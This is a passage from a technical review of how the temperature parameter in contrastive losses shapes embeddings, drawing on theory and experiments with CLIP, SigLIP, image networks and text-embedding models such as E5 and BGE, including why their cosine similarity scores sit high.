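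The more surprising conclusion is that the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings equals the number of dimensions that the two kinds of data share, however many dimensions the designers chose for the embedding. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions along which the embeddings vary.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose partners have the same embedding and the embeddings vary smoothly along k dimensions. At a low temperature, only negatives within about √τ of the anchor have much weight, and their share of the data is proportional to τ^(k/2). Each half of the loss then falls by (k/2) log 2, or about 0.35k, every time τ halves. At a low enough temperature, embeddings that vary along more dimensions therefore have a lower loss. But if the embeddings include something that partners do not share, partners no longer have the same embedding, which adds a penalty that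 grows like 1/τ. The best embeddings therefore vary along all of the shared dimensions and no others.

The paper's formal definition of intrinsic dimension is too weak to support this claim. It requires only a measurable one-to-one map from a k-dimensional set to the embeddings, and such a map can send a line onto a whole plane. Taken literally, the definition gives every embedding that varies at all an intrinsic dimension of one. The claim makes sense if the map is continuous or smooth, but the theorem does not require this.

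### Experiments on the joint optimum

In their simplest experiment, Gui and colleagues trained small five-layer networks with three-dimensional embeddings on pairs of 20-dimensional vectors. The two vectors in each pair shared their first two coordinates, and their other coordinates were independent random noise. On new data, the similarities of positive pairs clustered around 1, while those of negative pairs stayed below 1. The embeddings had an estimated intrinsic dimension of 2 instead of 3, and τ fell toward zero during training.

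They then tried five shared coordinates, either copied directly or passed through functions such as cubes and logarithms. They also tried three real datasets. The single-cell dataset measured gene activity and surface proteins in individual bone marrow cells. For the two image-text datasets, ImageNetV2 and YFCC, the inputs were embeddings from a trained CLIP model.

| Data | Training pairs | Embedding size at which accuracy levelled off | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
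|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 5 shared dimensions | 10,000 | 5 | about 5 |
| Single cells | 10,000 | about 10 | at most 10 |
| ImageNetV2 | 8,000 | about 20 | about 8 |
| YFCC | 8,000 | about 20 | about 9 |

The temperature fell toward zero on all of these datasets. Gui and colleagues take this as partial evidence that ideal encoders exist for the real data, but memorisation is a simpler explanation. A network trained for 800 epochs on at most 10,000 pairs may rank every training positive first by memorising the pairs, and by the ranking criterion τ then falls whether or not the two kinds of data share anything exactly. The learning rate for τ was also ten times the network's on the synthetic data and twice the network's on the real data. The dimension estimates support the theory more strongly, because memorisation alone would not explain why they stop growing when the embedding gets larger.

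The assumption about ideal encoders can fail even on the simplest data. With a two-layer network instead of the five-layer one, positive pairs ended up perpendicular, with a similarity of 0, which was also the highest similarity between any two items. The loss permits this because it depends only on differences between similarities. The estimated intrinsic dimension was still 2.

### Which embeddings reach zero loss

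Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, treat a finite set of N pairs, which is closer to real training. They mainly study the sigmoid loss of SigLIP, the image-text model that *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced. With s_ij for the similarity of image i and text j, and b for a second learned number, the bias, this pair-by-pair loss is

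$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sig}} = \sum_{i}\log\big(1+e^{-\beta s_{ii}+b}\big) + \sum_{i\neq j}\log\big(1+e^{\beta s_{ij}-b}\big)$$

The loss treats a pair as more likely matching than not when its similarity exceeds b/β. Bangachev and colleagues proved that training can drive the loss to zero with fixed embeddings if this one threshold can separate all positives from all negatives with some room to spare:

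$$s_{ii} \ge \theta + m \ \text{ for all } i, \qquad s_{ij} \le \theta - m \ \text{ for all } i\neq j, \qquad m > 0$$

θ is the threshold and m is the margin, which is half the gap between the lowest positive similarity and the highest negative similarity. If the bias stays at θβ while β grows without limit, the loss approaches zero roughly like exp(−mβ). Conversely, if a training run drives the loss to zero, a subsequence of its embeddings converges to an arrangement that satisfies the same inequalities, possibly with m = 0.

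InfoNCE can approach zero under a weaker condition than the sigmoid loss, because each anchor can have its own threshold. Suppose one photograph has similarity 0.3 to its caption and 0.1 to all others. Two other photographs, both of beagles, have similarity 0.8 to their own captions and 0.5 to each other's. Every positive is the largest value in its row and column of the similarity table, so the InfoNCE loss goes to zero as τ does. The sigmoid loss cannot reach zero, because it uses one threshold for all pairs and the negatives at 0.5 are above the positive at 0.3.

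For InfoNCE, the margin m is half the smallest gap of any anchor, and the loss shrinks like exp(−2mβ). The paper also gives exp(−mβ) for InfoNCE, but that rate applies to the sigmoid loss. For example, with two pairs at similarity 1 and negatives at −1, m is 1 and each half of the InfoNCE loss is log(1 + exp(−2β)).

Neither condition requires partners to coincide, embeddings to spread out or margins to be wide. Many different arrangements can therefore reach zero loss with a learned temperature, whereas with a fixed temperature the loss can be minimized by only a few, such as the simplex. Bangachev and colleagues use this freedom, along with additional conditions on the thresholds, to derive a separation between image and text embeddings.

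Zero loss implies perfect retrieval on the training items, since each item's nearest neighbour is its partner. Bangachev and colleagues extend this to small positive losses, but their guarantee requires the sigmoid loss summed over a batch to average less than log 2. A single pair on the wrong side of the threshold adds at least that much loss.

Eight released SigLIP models met a relaxed version of the separating condition on ImageNet photographs. After the lowest 5% of positives and the highest 5% of negatives were dropped, a threshold separated the rest in every model, with margins of 0.010 to 0.014. This allowance for outliers is generous, since 5% of the negatives in a batch of 32,768 would be more than 1,600 per anchor. The models with larger embeddings had wider margins, which fits the rule that more dimensions leave more room.

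A comparison of learned and fixed temperatures suggests a reason to let τ fall during training instead of starting it low. On synthetic data, training at a fixed inverse temperature β of about 10 or less gave embeddings that a threshold could not separate, or could separate only with a much smaller margin. Training at a fixed β far above 10 also failed, and the loss stayed well above zero even though embeddings with almost zero loss existed. Learning β avoided both problems. A high fixed β probably fails because most pairs have almost no gradient, whereas lowering τ gradually lets training arrange the embeddings first.

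### The case for a positive optimum

Both results concern data in which every item can be told apart from the others, and Gui and colleagues' theorem also requires partners to agree exactly on what they share. Image-text data often don't meet these conditions. If two different photographs have the same caption, the caption has a single embedding, and one photograph will be closer to it unless the two are exactly tied. When both are in the batch, the farther photograph then ranks below the closer one for its own caption.

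A different line of theory assumes that an anchor and its positive never match exactly. Zimmermann and colleagues developed it in 2021, and Zaliaduonis and colleagues restate and extend it. Each item has a hidden position on a sphere, and these positions are evenly spread. An anchor's positive is drawn from a von Mises–Fisher distribution centered on the anchor, with density proportional to exp(κs), where s is the similarity of the two hidden positions. The larger the concentration κ, the closer positives tend to be to their anchors.

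With unlimited negatives, InfoNCE equals a constant plus the cross-entropy between this distribution and the one that the embeddings imply, which has concentration 1/τ. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are identical. If the embeddings reproduce the hidden positions up to a rotation or reflection, this happens at

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

A higher temperature makes the implied scatter too wide. A lower one makes it too narrow, so ordinary positives count as very unlikely and the loss rises as τ goes to zero. Gui and colleagues' result corresponds to an infinite κ. They assume that the encoders can discard everything in which partners differ, but the encoders can't do that here because partners differ along every dimension.

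A positive optimum can still be extremely small. On a sphere in d dimensions, positives with average similarity s̄₊ correspond to a concentration of roughly κ ≈ s̄₊(d − s̄₊²)/(1 − s̄₊²), a standard approximation. The matching temperatures are:

| Average similarity of positives | 10 dimensions | 128 dimensions | 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.038 | 0.0094 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.012 | 0.0029 |
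| 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.0035 | 0.0009 |

Almost all points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular to any given anchor, so in 512 dimensions, even an average similarity of 0.2 means the embeddings are strongly concentrated around the anchor. If embeddings filled 512 dimensions evenly, the matching temperature would be below 0.01 for any average similarity above about 0.19. Real embeddings probably vary along far fewer dimensions, as Gui and colleagues' estimates suggest, which would make the matching temperature much higher.

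The result also depends on the embeddings having no spare dimension. If they have one, the scatter of the positives fixes only the ratio between τ and the spread of the embeddings, so a learned temperature can still drift downward without increasing the loss.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues note that real methods of making positive pairs often leave some features of an item unchanged. Cropping a photograph, for example, may never change what kind of animal it shows. Positives then cover only part of the sphere around the anchor, so no von Mises–Fisher distribution describes them. Embeddings that distort the hidden positions can then have a lower loss than faithful ones, so matching τ to the scatter no longer guarantees an accurate map of the data. Zaliaduonis and colleagues proved that correcting the loss for the missing region makes the faithful embeddings optimal again, though others may be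 equally good.

### What trained models learned

Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's temperature from falling below 0.01 because of training instability, which they do not explain. The steeper gradients and sharper curvature of the loss at low τ likely contribute, and both keep growing as τ falls. The bound probably matters because, by the ranking criterion, the loss strongly favors lowering τ further when a large network fits most of its batches.

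Radford and colleagues do not report the final values, but according to a 2024 study of continued pretraining, all CLIP models ended at the bound of β = 100. The code keeps β there as long as the gradient pushes it upward. During that time CLIP trains at a fixed temperature of 0.01, so the results on fixed low temperatures apply to it.

Open reproductions on smaller datasets have learned somewhat higher temperatures. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) used OpenCLIP's code to train 60 models, one for each combination of five image network sizes, six text network sizes and two datasets of captioned web images, CC3M (about 3 million pairs) and CC12M (about 12 million). The final β was between 57 and 86 on CC3M and between 69 and 92 on CC12M. These values correspond to temperatures of 0.011 to 0.018, so none of the models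 reached 0.01.

On CC12M, among text networks of at least 7 million parameters, larger ones learned lower temperatures, whatever the size of the image network. On CC3M this pattern broke down for the larger image networks. With the largest image network, β peaked at 79 for a text network of 18 million parameters and fell to 75 for one of 145 million. The best temperature depends on both the error rate and the width of the gaps, and a network that memorises a small dataset may widen its gaps enough to raise the best temperature. Char and colleagues do not test this explanation.

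SigLIP learns both the temperature and the bias. Training starts at β = 10 with a bias of −10, which SigLIP adds to the scaled similarity. An unrelated pair with similarity 0 therefore starts with a matching probability of about 0.00005, which is appropriate because nearly all pairs in a batch are negatives.

The starting values affect the result even though training can change them. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* compared several starting values for a medium-sized model trained on 900 million examples in batches of about 8,000 pairs. It measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where the model classifies photographs by comparing them with the class names, without training on the task.

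| Starting bias | Starting β | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10 | 63.0% |
| −10 | 1 | 61.0% |
| 0 | 10 | 61.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.7% |

For one SigLIP 2 model, Bangachev and colleagues report a learned β of about 117.8 and a bias of about −12.9. The temperature is 1/β, or about 0.0085, which is lower than CLIP allows. The threshold between matching and non-matching pairs is a similarity of 12.9/117.8, or about 0.11. Bangachev and colleagues give it as −0.11 because their formula subtracts the bias, but a negative threshold would not fit the released SigLIP models. In the first version, non-matching pairs have average similarities between −0.04 and 0, above −0.11, and matching pairs average around 0.1.

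### Lower loss and better embeddings

Lowering τ can reduce the loss by itself, so training losses at different temperatures are not comparable. Suppose every anchor has one negative. If every gap between positive and negative similarity is 0.01 and τ is 0.001, the loss is 0.00005. If every gap is 0.4 and τ is 0.07, the loss is 0.003, about 70 times as high, even though the gaps are 40 times as large. Part of the fall in loss late in training may therefore come from the falling temperature alone.

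Char and colleagues' results show that, in practice too, a model can have a lower loss without performing better. Their zero-shot score is an average over 30 classification and retrieval tasks that the models were not trained for. The models in the table all use the same medium-sized image network and were trained on CC12M.

| Text network | Learned β | Temperature τ | Average zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|---|
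| 18 million parameters | 80.6 | 0.0124 | 38.1% |
| 37 million parameters | 84.3 | 0.0119 | 38.2% |
| 63 million parameters | 87.0 | 0.0115 | 37.7% |
| 145 million parameters | 89.7 | 0.0111 | 37.0% |

The training loss and the learned temperature both fell with each larger text network, but the zero-shot score dropped after the second row. The drop is small, about a point, but it persisted in a test with three random seeds. Smaller image networks had larger drops.

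Stronger regularisation reversed the pattern. Char and colleagues doubled the weight decay on the largest text network and left the image network's unchanged. With each of four image networks, β fell from 87–90 to 80–83, the training loss rose, and the average zero-shot score improved by 1.7 to 2.7 points. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the text network during training, had similar effects on β and the scores.

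These experiments changed the networks, not the temperature, so they do not establish that a lower temperature caused the worse scores. On held-out pairs from CC12M, models with an oversized text network matched images and captions better than the models with the best zero-shot scores, so the larger text networks had not simply memorised their training pairs. They did worse on other kinds of data, and neither the training loss nor the learned temperature measures performance there.

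## How temperature changes the distribution of similarity scores

Low temperatures seem to have opposite effects on image and text models. In image networks trained from scratch, a lower τ spreads the embeddings more evenly over the sphere, so unrelated images have similarities near 0. But several widely used text-embedding models give unrelated texts similarities of 0.7 or more, and their developers attribute this to training at τ = 0.01.

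### A temperature sweep on image networks

Wang and Liu trained networks at 12 temperatures on each of four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet100 and SVHN (photographed house-number digits). They used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet100 and the smaller ResNet-18 for the others. They trained each network for 200 passes through the data, using stored embeddings of the training images as negatives. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a linear classifier on the frozen networks.

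| Temperature τ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76.10 | 49.80 | 88.96 | 63.91 |
| 0.07 | 79.75 | 51.82 | 92.55 | 71.53 |
| 0.1 | 81.82 | 52.46 | 94.21 | 74.59 |
| 0.2 | 83.78 | 56.05 | 95.46 | 75.41 |
| 0.3 | 83.27 | 56.44 | 95.47 | 75.10 |
| 0.4 | 83.22 | 55.47 | 95.36 | 72.98 |
| 0.5 | 82.54 | 54.17 | 94.66 | 71.10 |
| 0.6 | 82.97 | 53.05 | 94.47 | 70.47 |
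| 0.7 | 82.69 | 50.99 | 94.17 | 69.03 |
| 0.8 | 82.67 | 50.08 | 93.22 | 67.91 |
| 0.9 | 81.97 | 50.21 | 92.66 | 65.93 |
| 1.0 | 82.21 | 48.33 | 92.07 | 65.49 |

Accuracy peaks at τ = 0.2 or 0.3 on every dataset. On ImageNet100, halving τ from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers accuracy by 10.7 points, slightly more than raising it from 0.2 to 1 does. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at τ = 1 is only 1.6 points below the peak.

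These figures come from the paper's supplement. The main text gives 63.57% instead of 65.49% for ImageNet100 at τ = 1, but the difference does not affect the shape of the curve.

### Uniformity and tolerance

Wang and Liu explained the peak with two measurements, uniformity and tolerance. They flipped the sign of uniformity so that higher values mean a more even spread. Tolerance is the average similarity of images that share a class label. When it is high, these images are still close together after training, even though the loss treats them as negatives.

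| Measure and dataset | τ = 0.07 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity, CIFAR-10 | 3.86 | 3.60 | 3.17 | 2.96 |
| Uniformity, CIFAR-100 | 3.86 | 3.60 | 3.18 | 2.96 |
| Uniformity, SVHN | 3.88 | 3.65 | 3.27 | 3.05 |
| Uniformity, ImageNet100 | 3.917 | 3.693 | 3.323 | 3.08 |
| Tolerance, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.178 | 0.333 | 0.372 |
| Tolerance, CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 0.269 | 0.331 | 0.343 |
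| Tolerance, SVHN | 0.032 | 0.137 | 0.186 | 0.197 |
| Tolerance, ImageNet100 | 0.093 | 0.380 | 0.427 | 0.456 |

Raising the temperature lowers uniformity and raises tolerance on all four datasets, a trade-off Wang and Liu call the uniformity-tolerance dilemma. Uniformity, an even spread of embeddings, keeps different images distinguishable, but a classifier also needs images of the same class to be near each other. At a low temperature, the loss pushes hardest on an anchor's nearest neighbours, which are often images of the same class. At a high temperature, it pushes almost equally on all negatives, so it leaves these neighbours close but does little to separate similar images of different classes.

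The uniformity scores give an upper bound on the average similarity of two random images. They are consistent with a kernel with t = 2, for which a perfectly even spread in 128 dimensions, a common embedding size, would score about 3.94. With this kernel, the average similarity is at most (4 − uniformity score)/4. On ImageNet100, this bound is 0.02 at τ = 0.07, 0.08 at τ = 0.3 and 0.23 at τ = 1.

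Comparing tolerance with these figures gives how much more similar two images of the same class are, on average, than two random images. The difference is at most 0.09 at τ = 0.07 and at least 0.30 at τ = 0.3. The lower temperature therefore removes most of the class structure from the similarities, although a linear classifier on the embeddings still reaches 71.5% accuracy.

Uniformity and tolerance do not fully determine accuracy. Wang and Liu also trained networks with InfoNCE restricted to each anchor's nearest negatives. On ImageNet100 at τ = 0.3, this version had a uniformity of 3.932 and a tolerance of 0.096, almost the same as ordinary InfoNCE at τ = 0.07, but its accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 71.5% for ordinary InfoNCE. With the restriction, accuracy also depended much less on temperature, staying between 73.8% and 75.0% from τ = 0.2 to τ = 1. Choosing the nearest negatives explicitly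 has some of the same effect as lowering the temperature.

### Why positives are closer at high temperature

Wang and Liu also compared each anchor's similarity to its positive with its similarities to its ten nearest negatives. As τ rose, the positive similarities moved closer to 1, but the gap between them and the similarities to the nearest negatives narrowed. At a high temperature, the network therefore gives nearly the same embedding to two altered copies of an image, and similar embeddings to other images that resemble them.

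Their explanation is that an anchor's hardest negatives often share content with its positive, so pushing the anchor away from them interferes with pulling it toward the positive. The gradient moves the anchor toward its positive and away from a weighted average of its negatives. At a high temperature, that average weights all negatives almost equally and lies near the centre of the sphere if the embeddings are spread out, so the anchor moves almost straight toward its positive. At a low temperature, the average is close to the nearest negative.

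Suppose an anchor has similarity 0.8 to both its positive and its nearest negative, and those two have similarity 0.9 to each other. For the same total push, a small step raises the anchor's similarity to its positive 3.6 times as much when the negatives average to the centre of the sphere as when the nearest negative receives the whole push.

At a low temperature, the gradient on the positive also fades at a smaller gap between its similarity and those of the negatives, so little remains to bring its similarity closer to 1.

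### High baseline scores in text-embedding models

E5 is a family of text-embedding models described in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (2022). On the Hugging Face page for *E5-large*, the developers write that the model's similarity scores fall between about 0.7 and 1.0. They call this expected and attribute it to the low temperature of 0.01, adding that only the order of the scores matters in retrieval.

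BGE, a family of models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), had the same property. According to BAAI's *bge-large-en-v1.5* model card, the original models also used a temperature of 0.01, so their similarity scores lay roughly between 0.6 and 1. A score above 0.5 therefore does not indicate that two sentences are similar. BAAI released version 1.5 partly to ease the problem.

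Users of the E5 models have posted many examples. GiliGold, in *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, reported 0.75 for a sentence about company profits and one about painting a canvas. The random letters "ajkshdk" and the word "here" scored 0.82. karmiq, in *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, scored the same words with multilingual E5 and with a model from the Sentence Transformers library:

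| Word compared with "cat" | Multilingual E5 | Sentence Transformers model |
|---|---|---|
| mouse | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| house | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| clock | 0.87 | 0.04 |

The order is the same, but the E5 model's scores differ by only 0.03. An E5 developer replied that Sentence Transformers models use a temperature of 0.05 by default, five times E5's.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports the average similarity of random text pairs for 19 models. The table shows eight of them. Plain language models are trained to predict text, without a contrastive loss.

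| Model | Type | Average similarity of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Plain language model | 0.996 |
| RoBERTa-base | Plain language model | 0.954 |
| BERT-base | Plain language model | 0.549 |
| Mistral-7B | Plain language model | 0.466 |
| E5-large | Text-embedding model | 0.696 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | Text-embedding model | 0.406 |
| BGE-large | Text-embedding model | 0.308 |
| all-mpnet-base | Text-embedding model | 0.016 |

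Points spread evenly over a sphere in 1,024 dimensions, the size of E5-large's embeddings, would have an average similarity of 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so E5-large's embeddings are very far from evenly spread. The figure for BGE-large is below the range BAAI gave for its original models, presumably because Parupudi tested version 1.5.

The plain language models also have high average similarity scores, so a text-embedding model that starts from one begins training with its embeddings bunched together. Whether they stay bunched depends on how far apart they must be for the loss to be low.

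### The gap that a temperature requires

Suppose an anchor has M negatives that are all equally similar to it. The softmax gives the positive a probability p when the gap between its similarity and theirs is

$$g = \tau\,\log\frac{M\,p}{1-p}$$

For p = 99% and M = 1,023, the gap is τ log(99 × 1,023), or about 11.5τ. The next table gives the gap for 1,023 negatives and for 32,767, which is close to the number E5 used. Its last column shows how similar the negatives can be to the anchor if the positive has the maximum similarity of 1.

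| Temperature τ | Required gap, 1,023 negatives | Required gap, 32,767 negatives | Highest similarity of the 32,767 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.07 | 0.81 | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | 2.31 | 3.00 | impossible |

At τ = 0.2, even with 1,023 negatives, giving the positive a probability of 99% would require a gap of more than 2 between its cosine similarity to the anchor and the negatives'. This is impossible because cosine similarity only ranges from −1 to 1. At τ = 0.1, the positives in a large batch still cannot all reach 99%, because the anchors cannot all have gaps much above 1. The loss therefore keeps pushing the embeddings apart however well training has gone.

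At τ = 0.01, the loss is already small when negatives are at 0.75 and positives at 0.90. Unrelated sentences can therefore score 0.79 during training and produce almost no gradient if the positive scores far enough above them, contrary to what one user reasoned in *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, a discussion of the GTE text-embedding model. With 1,023 negatives at 0.79 and a positive at 0.95, the softmax gives all the negatives together a probability of about 0.01%.

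Real negatives vary in similarity, which somewhat raises the lead the positive needs. If their similarities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, the positive's similarity must exceed their average by an additional 0.03²/(2τ), or 0.045 at τ = 0.01. With 32,767 negatives, the required lead rises from 0.15 to about 0.20, which still fits easily within E5's range of 0.7 to 1.0.

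The bunching can also persist because the loss stays the same when τ and all differences between similarities shrink by the same factor. Raising the baseline similarity of evenly spread embeddings from 0 to 0.70, as in E5-large, shrinks the differences to 30% of their original size, so the bunched embeddings have the same loss at τ = 0.01 as the evenly spread ones at τ = 0.033. Mager and colleagues describe a similar freedom in image-text models, where compressing the similarities without changing their ranking gathers the negatives into a tight cluster.

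Spreading bunched embeddings would still lower the loss at a fixed τ by widening the gaps. But at τ = 0.01, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each additional 0.01 of gap, so very little gradient remains to spread them further.

### Testing the mechanism in text models

In *On Isotropy, Contextualization and Learning Dynamics of Contrastive-based Sentence Representation Learning*, Xiao, Long and Al Moubayed (2022) tested the effect of temperature by changing nothing else. They trained mpnet-base, a plain language model whose embeddings are bunched together, on 314,000 sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, using batches of 64 and temperatures of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. Every 200 steps, they measured the average similarity of random words from different sentences.

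This average fell as the temperature rose, as we would expect from the required gaps. With 63 negatives, giving the positive a probability of 99% requires a similarity gap of 0.22 at τ = 0.025, 0.44 at 0.05 and 0.87 at 0.1, so only the highest temperature forces the embeddings most of the way apart.

Xiao and colleagues explain the result somewhat differently, treating a similarity of 0 as a threshold below which negatives contribute almost nothing to the loss. They conclude that pushing negatives to −1 instead of 0 requires twice the temperature. The formula gives the same factor of two, because moving negatives from 0 to −1 doubles the gap between the positive and negative similarities from 1 to 2. But 0 has no special role in InfoNCE. Negatives at 0.7 also contribute almost nothing if the positive is at 0.95 and τ is 0.01.

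Parupudi found that contrastive training lowered the average similarity of random pairs only from 0.466 in Mistral-7B to 0.406 in E5-Mistral-7B, which was built from it. Xiao and colleagues found a much larger change in all-mpnet-base-v2, where contrastive training almost eliminated the bunching in mpnet-base's output. These models differ in size and training data as well as temperature, so the comparison shows only that the original arrangement can survive contrastive training.

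The starting arrangement may not account for all of E5-large's bunching. Its average of 0.696 is higher than BERT-base's 0.549, although the network it started from may have been more bunched than BERT-base. E5 users also put "query" or "passage" in front of every text, which could give all the embeddings a common component. When Banso asked about the high scores in *Possible Vector Collaps Issue*, an E5 developer agreed that the embeddings concentrate in one area but only suspected that the low temperature was the cause.

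The bunching is not necessary for good results, since version 1.5 of BGE has less of it and scores slightly higher than the original. On a benchmark of 56 tasks, the large English model's average rose from 64.0 to 64.2, and its sentence similarity score rose from 81.6 to 83.1. BAAI does not explain in the model card how it changed the distribution.

### How the two findings fit together

Wang and Liu's image networks had about 120,000 negatives per anchor on ImageNet100, far more than Xiao and colleagues' text models. With that many negatives, giving the positive a probability of 99% at τ = 0.07 would require a gap of 1.14 between positive and negative similarities, which is not possible across a whole dataset. Tightly clustered embeddings would therefore have a high loss at every temperature from 0.07 up, so training had to spread them. Raising τ further did not make the spread more even,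 because the loss then became less selective in pushing nearby images apart.

The temperature affects the spread by setting how large a gap the loss requires and how strongly the push concentrates on close neighbours. Starting from a very low value, raising τ spreads bunched embeddings by requiring wider gaps. Once the required gap is as wide as the sphere allows, raising τ further mainly weakens the push between neighbours, and clusters form.

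By this reasoning, the most even spread should occur near the temperature where the required gap reaches 1:

| Negatives per anchor | Temperature at which the required gap is 1 |
|---|---|
| 63 | 0.11 |
| 1,023 | 0.087 |
| 32,767 | 0.067 |
| 120,000 | 0.061 |

Xiao and colleagues used only temperatures below the table's value for 63 negatives, and higher temperatures gave a more even spread. Wang and Liu found that higher temperatures gave a less even spread, but almost all of their temperatures were above the table's values for their datasets. These values are rough, since a target other than 99% would shift them, and the two experiments used different networks, data and measures of spread. Varying the temperature from 0.01 to 1 with one pretrained network would test the prediction directly.

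The high baseline scores are consistent with the theory of ideal arrangements on the sphere. At a very low fixed temperature, embeddings with the widest gaps still have the lowest possible loss, but text-embedding models stop far from that arrangement because reaching it would reduce the loss very little.

### Temperature and the target probabilities

Cheng, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding InfoNCE*, derive a related result by looking at the probabilities that the softmax should give instead of the similarities. They describe data augmentation with a table A, in which A_kj is the probability that altering item k produces the view j. For two views i and j, two numbers matter:

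- c₁ is the average of A_ki × A_kj over all items k. It is the probability that two altered copies of one random item are the views i and j.
- c₂ is the average of A_ki times the average of A_kj. It is the probability of getting the same two views from two independently drawn items.

Write P_ij for the softmax probability that anchor i gives to view j among n candidates. The views attract each other when they form a positive pair, with a strength proportional to c₁(1 − P_ij)/τ. They repel each other when they form a negative pair, with a strength proportional to (n − 1)c₂P_ij/τ. The two forces balance when

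$$P_{ij} = \frac{c_1}{c_1 + (n-1)\,c_2}$$

The temperature divides both forces, so it cancels out. According to Cheng and colleagues, the data and the augmentation therefore fix the target probabilities, and changing τ changes only the similarities that produce them. The definition of the softmax gives the size of the change. For two candidates j and k of the same anchor,

$$s_{ij} - s_{ik} = \tau\,\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_{ik}}$$

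If the probabilities stay the same as τ decreases, the differences between similarities shrink in proportion to τ. The baseline similarity can be anything, because adding a constant to every score does not affect the probabilities.

Cheng and colleagues tested the formula on 4,000 artificial graphs from three classes, with a known table of transition probabilities and batches of 1,000. For two views from the first class, c₁ is 0.11 and c₂ is 0.09, so the formula predicts a probability of 0.00122. For one view from the first class and one from the third, it predicts 0.00087. To produce these probabilities, the similarities of the two pairs must differ by 0.34 at τ = 1, but would need to differ by only 0.0034 at τ = 0.01.

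The measured probabilities were 0.00115 and 0.00089. Random guessing would give every candidate a probability of 0.001, so the first measurement is only 0.00015 above chance, about two-thirds of the predicted 0.00022. The three classes were in the correct order for every anchor class.

The formula also assumes that the network can produce whatever similarities the target requires. Cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so the target may be out of reach at a high temperature. If altered copies of two photographs never look alike, c₁ is 0 and the target probability is 0, which no finite difference in similarity can produce at a positive temperature. When the target is out of reach, lowering τ does change the probabilities, bringing them closer to the target.

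Cheng and colleagues found a similar departure from the theory in their own temperature experiments. As they raised τ on the artificial graphs, the measured P_ij systematically fell and embeddings of different classes became more similar. The idea of a fixed target therefore works best when the temperature is low enough for the network to reach that target.

The text models behave roughly as the formula suggests. In karmiq's comparison, the scores for "mouse" and "clock" differ by 0.026 in the E5 model and by 0.27 in the Sentence Transformers model. E5's gap is about a tenth as large, and its temperature is probably a fifth as high. Differences in the models' training data and networks could explain the rest of the reduction.

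### Thresholds that do not carry over

Many programs apply a fixed cutoff to similarity scores. A program that removes duplicate texts, for example, may merge two entries when their similarity reaches 0.8. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) tested that cutoff on six text-embedding models, using 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8.

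| Model | Agreement with the human order | Pairs scoring at least 0.8 | Accepted pairs that people also rated at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| bge-base (version 1.5) | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

The second column is a rank correlation, which is 1 when a model orders the pairs exactly as people do. E5 had the highest correlation of the six models, but a cutoff of 0.8 on its scores would accept most pairs, and people considered fewer than a third of those very similar. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had average human ratings of 0.70 to 0.76 for paraphrase-mpnet, all-MiniLM and all-mpnet, but about 0.2 for E5 and GTE.

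Temperature is probably not the only reason for these differences, since the models also had different training data. Whatever the cause, users have to choose a new cutoff for each model. BAAI's developers advise choosing one, such as 0.8, 0.85 or 0.9, from the scores on the user's own data.

Rescaling the scores is another option. An E5 developer suggested 2(s − 0.85)/0.3, which maps the range from 0.7 to 1.0 onto −1 to 1. GiliGold's pair about profits and painting would then score about −0.7. karmiq instead rescaled each list of scores so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. This makes a single list easier to read, but each word's score then depends on the other words in the list, so the same cutoff means something different for each query.

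For each model, Tacheny used 5,749 other rated pairs to fit an increasing curve that converts cosine similarities into human ratings. When the curve was S-shaped and the cutoff on the converted scores was 0.8, people agreed with 80% to 85% of the accepted pairs for every model. An increasing curve cannot reverse the order of two pairs, and users can apply it without recomputing embeddings.

The converted scores still depend on the ratings used to fit the curves. Tacheny applied the same curves to two datasets whose raters had judged relatedness rather than similarity, and the converted scores were too low for all six models. For paraphrase-mpnet, they were further from the human ratings than the raw cosines were. The conversion still brought the models' scores much closer to one another. On one of the two datasets, the average difference between two models' scores for the same pair fell from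 0.17 to about 0.07.

### Rankings and other similarity measures

A high baseline does not by itself harm search, because search depends only on the order of the scores. Adding a constant to every similarity, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves that order unchanged. Models can still order scores differently for other reasons. In Tacheny's tests, two models disagreed about which of two sentence pairs was more similar in 8% to 15% of all such comparisons, and rescaling cannot remove that disagreement.

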